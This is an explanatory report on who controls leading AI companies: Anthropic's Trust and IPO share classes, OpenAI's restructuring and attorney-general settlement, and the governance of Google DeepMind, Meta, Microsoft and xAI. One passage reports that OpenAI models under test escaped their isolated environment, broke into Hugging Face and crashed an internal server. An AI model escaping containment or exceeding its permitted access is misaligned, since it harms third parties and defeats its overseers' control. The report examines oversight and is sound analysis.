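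Cuéllar's departure raised a separate problem about trustees' independence. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported on 4 August that Cuéllar would become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for little more than six months. Trustees are not allowed to hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who might later want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

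### Going public

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and completed the sale in November. The filing set out new classes of stock that divide control between the Trust and the founders.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
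| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

The Trust's majority and the founders' 50.1% apply to different votes. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees choose most of the board, while the founders normally decide the remaining seats and any other matters put to a general stockholder vote. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders.

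The founders keep this power even if they sell or give away nearly all their stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the power ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The Trust's stock has no expiry date. KSL adds that once the founders' special stock is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the whole board at once.

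The Trust's power has no expiry date, but it is not necessarily permanent, because on Mowshowitz's reading founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This largely reverses the danger that Stein-Perlman described in 2024, since public investors now "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, according to Anthropic.

Much the same combination of leaders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and some would probably side with the trustees if a test result were frightening. But they also own stock that would lose value in a long pause. How well the Trust is protected depends on how many of them have to agree and what they would know when they voted.

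Some questions from 2024 now have firmer answers. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the Trust Agreement with the filing, so outsiders can now read the amendment rules and the enforcement clause. When the Trust was down to three members, a commenter had wondered whether stockholders had voted to shrink it. They had not, as Lichtenberg reports that it still has five seats, one of them vacant.

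The filing also confirms that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Rijo found a 12% cap on Amazon's stake in the exhibits. The new structure has no seat for the investors' director, whose consent was so important under the 61% clause. The Trust and the founders' company can together elect the whole board, so the Investors' Rights Agreement matters much less to the balance of power than it did in 2025.

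Google still has some financial leverage. Rijo reports that it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and a company that withdrew a dangerous product might well miss them. But Anthropic now depends less on any one backer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the money it kept from the offering and an accompanying private sale at about $117 billion, which would pay for a long pause if the people in charge wanted one.

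## What did AI Lab Watch say about OpenAI and the other companies, and what happened there?

AI Lab Watch studied Anthropic's structure more closely than any other company's. Stein-Perlman published a list of questions about OpenAI in May 2024 and kept a record of incidents that cast doubt on the company's integrity. After a long public fight with other critics, OpenAI replaced much of the structure he had asked about.

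### The questions to OpenAI

After the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on the company's mission. In *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman asked for the details, especially of the guidelines and the whistleblower policy. He also asked what OpenAI owed its investors and whether they had any formal powers. His other questions were what the board could do beyond its role in the company's safety policy, and what OpenAI planned for the profit cap.

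When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and warned investors to think of their money almost as a donation. The cap also mattered for safety, because an investor who has reached it gains nothing from further growth and so has less reason to oppose a pause.

Stein-Perlman also asked what access Microsoft had to OpenAI's models and what exactly OpenAI had promised it. He believed that OpenAI had to share even dangerous models with Microsoft, although OpenAI's safety policy did not bind Microsoft. If so, OpenAI could keep every promise in the policy while Microsoft released the same model unsafely.

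OpenAI did not answer, but part of the answer came out that autumn, when Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto any change to its rights to those profits. Some newer investors hoped Microsoft would give up part of these rights, because the rights lowered the value of their own shares. So at least one investor had a formal power that would matter in any restructuring.

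Stein-Perlman had also asked several companies to promise that they did not use non-disparagement agreements. Later in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign such an agreement. He collected reports on this and on OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. The agreements are relevant to who controls a company because its board depends on staff to tell it what is going wrong.

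He was wary of drawing larger conclusions from such incidents. He had wanted the AI Lab Watch page on integrity to compare the companies, but gave up because he had little confidence in his high-level judgments. A company that makes more public commitments has more to break, so a long entry on the page may partly reflect openness.

Stein-Perlman appears to have published no analysis of OpenAI's restructuring, though other people argued against it. His *Lab governance reading list* had a section on OpenAI because the course he wrote it for focused on that company. The section covered OpenAI's safety policy, a report on tests of one model and his own integrity entries, but not who controlled the company.

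### The plan, the retreat and the settlement

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run its business. The nonprofit would become a minority stockholder, with its own staff, and would fund charitable work in fields such as health and education. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. It also said the change would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in history.

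Investors reportedly had another reason to want the change because the nonprofit's board had just shown that it might fire the chief executive. The law professors Fan and Nguyen link the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit business to friction on the board, a "management coup" and the departure of safety researchers. Anyone investing billions of dollars in OpenAI could reasonably worry that this would happen again.

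In April 2025 a group of former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to block the plan. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* summarises their argument. OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit controlled the business to keep the pursuit of profit from determining how AGI was used. If that is right, a large endowment is poor compensation for losing control, because a charity that gives grants to hospitals cannot stop the release of a dangerous model.

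OpenAI retreated in May 2025, when its board announced that the business would still become a public benefit corporation, but that the nonprofit would control it and own a large stake. Critics were wary. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, devoted a podcast episode to the announcement, titled *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* "Control" could mean anything from daily authority over safety to a rarely used right to appoint directors, and OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps.

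The attorneys general settled much of this in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, followed by concessions on charitable assets, safety and OpenAI's presence in the state. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the open letter, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be a rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

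| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit's board ran the whole group | Stockholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | The nonprofit, through special Class N stock |
| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board, for the sake of the mission | The company's directors, balancing mission and returns | The company's directors, for the mission alone; a nonprofit committee can halt releases |
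| Overlapping boards | One board | Separate leadership for the nonprofit | All but one nonprofit director also on the company's board |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value for independent advisers to set | About 26%, plus rights to more shares if the company does extremely well |

The rule on safety decisions goes further than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, and further than Anthropic's arrangement, in which even the Trust's directors owe legal duties to stockholders. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the company's mission and any charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's Class N stock. It must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to either, which gives the attorneys general time to object.

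The wording on directors is less reassuring, because the nonprofit has the "sole power to appoint" them but only "the power to remove" them, so someone else might also be able to remove them.

The new arrangement needed Microsoft's agreement, and Nolan (2025) thought Microsoft had, on the surface, won substantial concessions in return. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, slightly more than the nonprofit, but its shares do not let it appoint the directors.

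### Did the nonprofit gain or lose money?

OpenAI's claim about a richer nonprofit is partly right. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the investors' caps added up to $300 billion, and that the nonprofit received nothing until investors had reached them. Compare this with a 26% share of everything:

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
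| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these figures, the nonprofit does better with shares until profits reach about $405 billion, and worse after that. Its rights to extra shares would narrow the gap at higher profits but probably not close it. The nonprofit would therefore get much less under the new arrangement if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case OpenAI designed the caps for.

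In January, the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) described the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as the largest in the United States. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its holdings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the restructuring closed only in late October and shares in a private company are hard to spend. The foundation has since promised at least $1 billion over a year, which is still less than 1% of its wealth.

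### Nonprofit control in practice

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, acknowledges that the committee "has teeth" and asks whether it will use these powers.

The committee has used these powers at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models. This is the best evidence so far that nonprofit control affects what OpenAI does. But Kolter did not say when or why the delays happened. They may have been short and easy for OpenAI to accept, and a committee learns little about its power until it asks for a major sacrifice.

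That July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's September update, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

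Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. The attack happened during testing, before there was any release for the committee to halt. The committee has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or said how broadly it interprets that right. If that right does not cover internal tests, the nonprofit's strongest power applies too late to prevent accidents like this one.

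The coalition found no sign that the foundation had any staff to help the committee oversee the company. The foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI had proposed a similar role for the nonprofit in December 2024 but later dropped the plan.

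The coalition checked 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed that it was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as possible breaches: the rule on safety decisions, the resources due to the nonprofit, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. These judgments come from opponents of the restructuring, and a bad accident does not prove that directors put profit first. But the coalition gave OpenAI credit for Kolter's delays, and its complaint about secrecy is easy to check. OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of the conflict-of-interest policy it had announced before Stein-Perlman sent his questions.

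The overlap between the boards has shrunk slightly. The settlement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and in September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano also joined the safety committee and said publicly that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI's committee now has the kind of specialist that Anthropic's Trust has lacked since he left.

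He and Kolter are still only two of 11 directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, calls this the bare minimum and points to the other directors' business interests. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, and Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI. Because of such ties, most of the people who would have to order an expensive pause could have a personal reason to avoid one, whatever the rule on safety decisions requires. The ties do not show that anyone voted improperly.

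A stock-market listing would test the settlement again. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowered OpenAI's valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the settlement. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N stock and the safety committee's contract would both survive a listing.

### Google DeepMind

OpenAI's nonprofit at least has legal rights against the business. Stein-Perlman's impression was that "when push comes to shove, Google can do whatever it wants with DeepMind", and that DeepMind's leaders had "no hard power". He asked Google DeepMind to correct him if he was wrong, and it sent no correction.

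The history supports his view. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that, after years of talks, Google had turned down a request from DeepMind's founders for more legal independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab. A parent company can normally replace the managers of a business it owns outright. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, in turn controlled its parent company, Alphabet, with just over half of the votes in 2025.

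This describes formal power. DeepMind's leaders may have considerable practical power, because Google needs them and their researchers, who could leave for a rival. OpenAI's staff used that kind of power in November 2023 to bring back their chief executive. Such power would help DeepMind resist a dangerous release only if enough of its people cared about stopping it.

Google and DeepMind also had several internal bodies with safety duties, including a Responsible AI Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and an Advanced Technology Review Council. Stein-Perlman could not tell from outside whether they made anything safer. He asked what each was responsible for, what powers it had, and whether any had an explicit mandate to prevent extreme risks. The answers would matter even if Google could dissolve the councils at will, because a body that reviews every launch can catch mistakes that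 top executives don't want to make, though it is much less useful when they have seen the danger and want to go ahead.

DeepMind's entry on the integrity page was short. When a reader asked how significant this was, AI Lab Watch's author gave the company some credit for mostly not getting caught in lies or broken promises. He added that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the people around him were especially aware of what happened at Anthropic.

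### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

AI Lab Watch judged these three companies almost entirely on their safety practices, and their low scores in 2025 are not evidence of who controls them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls the company. He owns most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025. He is therefore better protected than almost anyone else in the industry if he decides to pause a dangerous project, but no one at Meta can make him pause one. Stein-Perlman asked when Meta would stop releasing its models and whether it tested for autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without human help.

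Microsoft has no controlling stockholder, and its shareholders elect the board. Stein-Perlman was more interested in the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft said the safety board had reviewed models including GPT-4. He wanted to know what level of ability triggered a review, how the reviews worked and whether Microsoft would publish the results. A month later The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the safety board's approval. If so, the safety board's formal power had not been enough to stop Microsoft.

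Stein-Perlman was harshest about xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. In 2025 he wrote a post called *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and he noted that xAI had not replied. He had earlier said he knew of no integrity incidents there apart from Musk's personal conduct, but only because xAI never talked about safety. He warned readers not to conclude that the company was trustworthy.

The post discussed xAI's safety policy but not its legal form. Musk had set xAI up in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. In August 2025, CNBC reported that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without public notice, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. If Dan H read the 2024 scorecard correctly, it gave companies points for a legal status that xAI could drop without telling the public.
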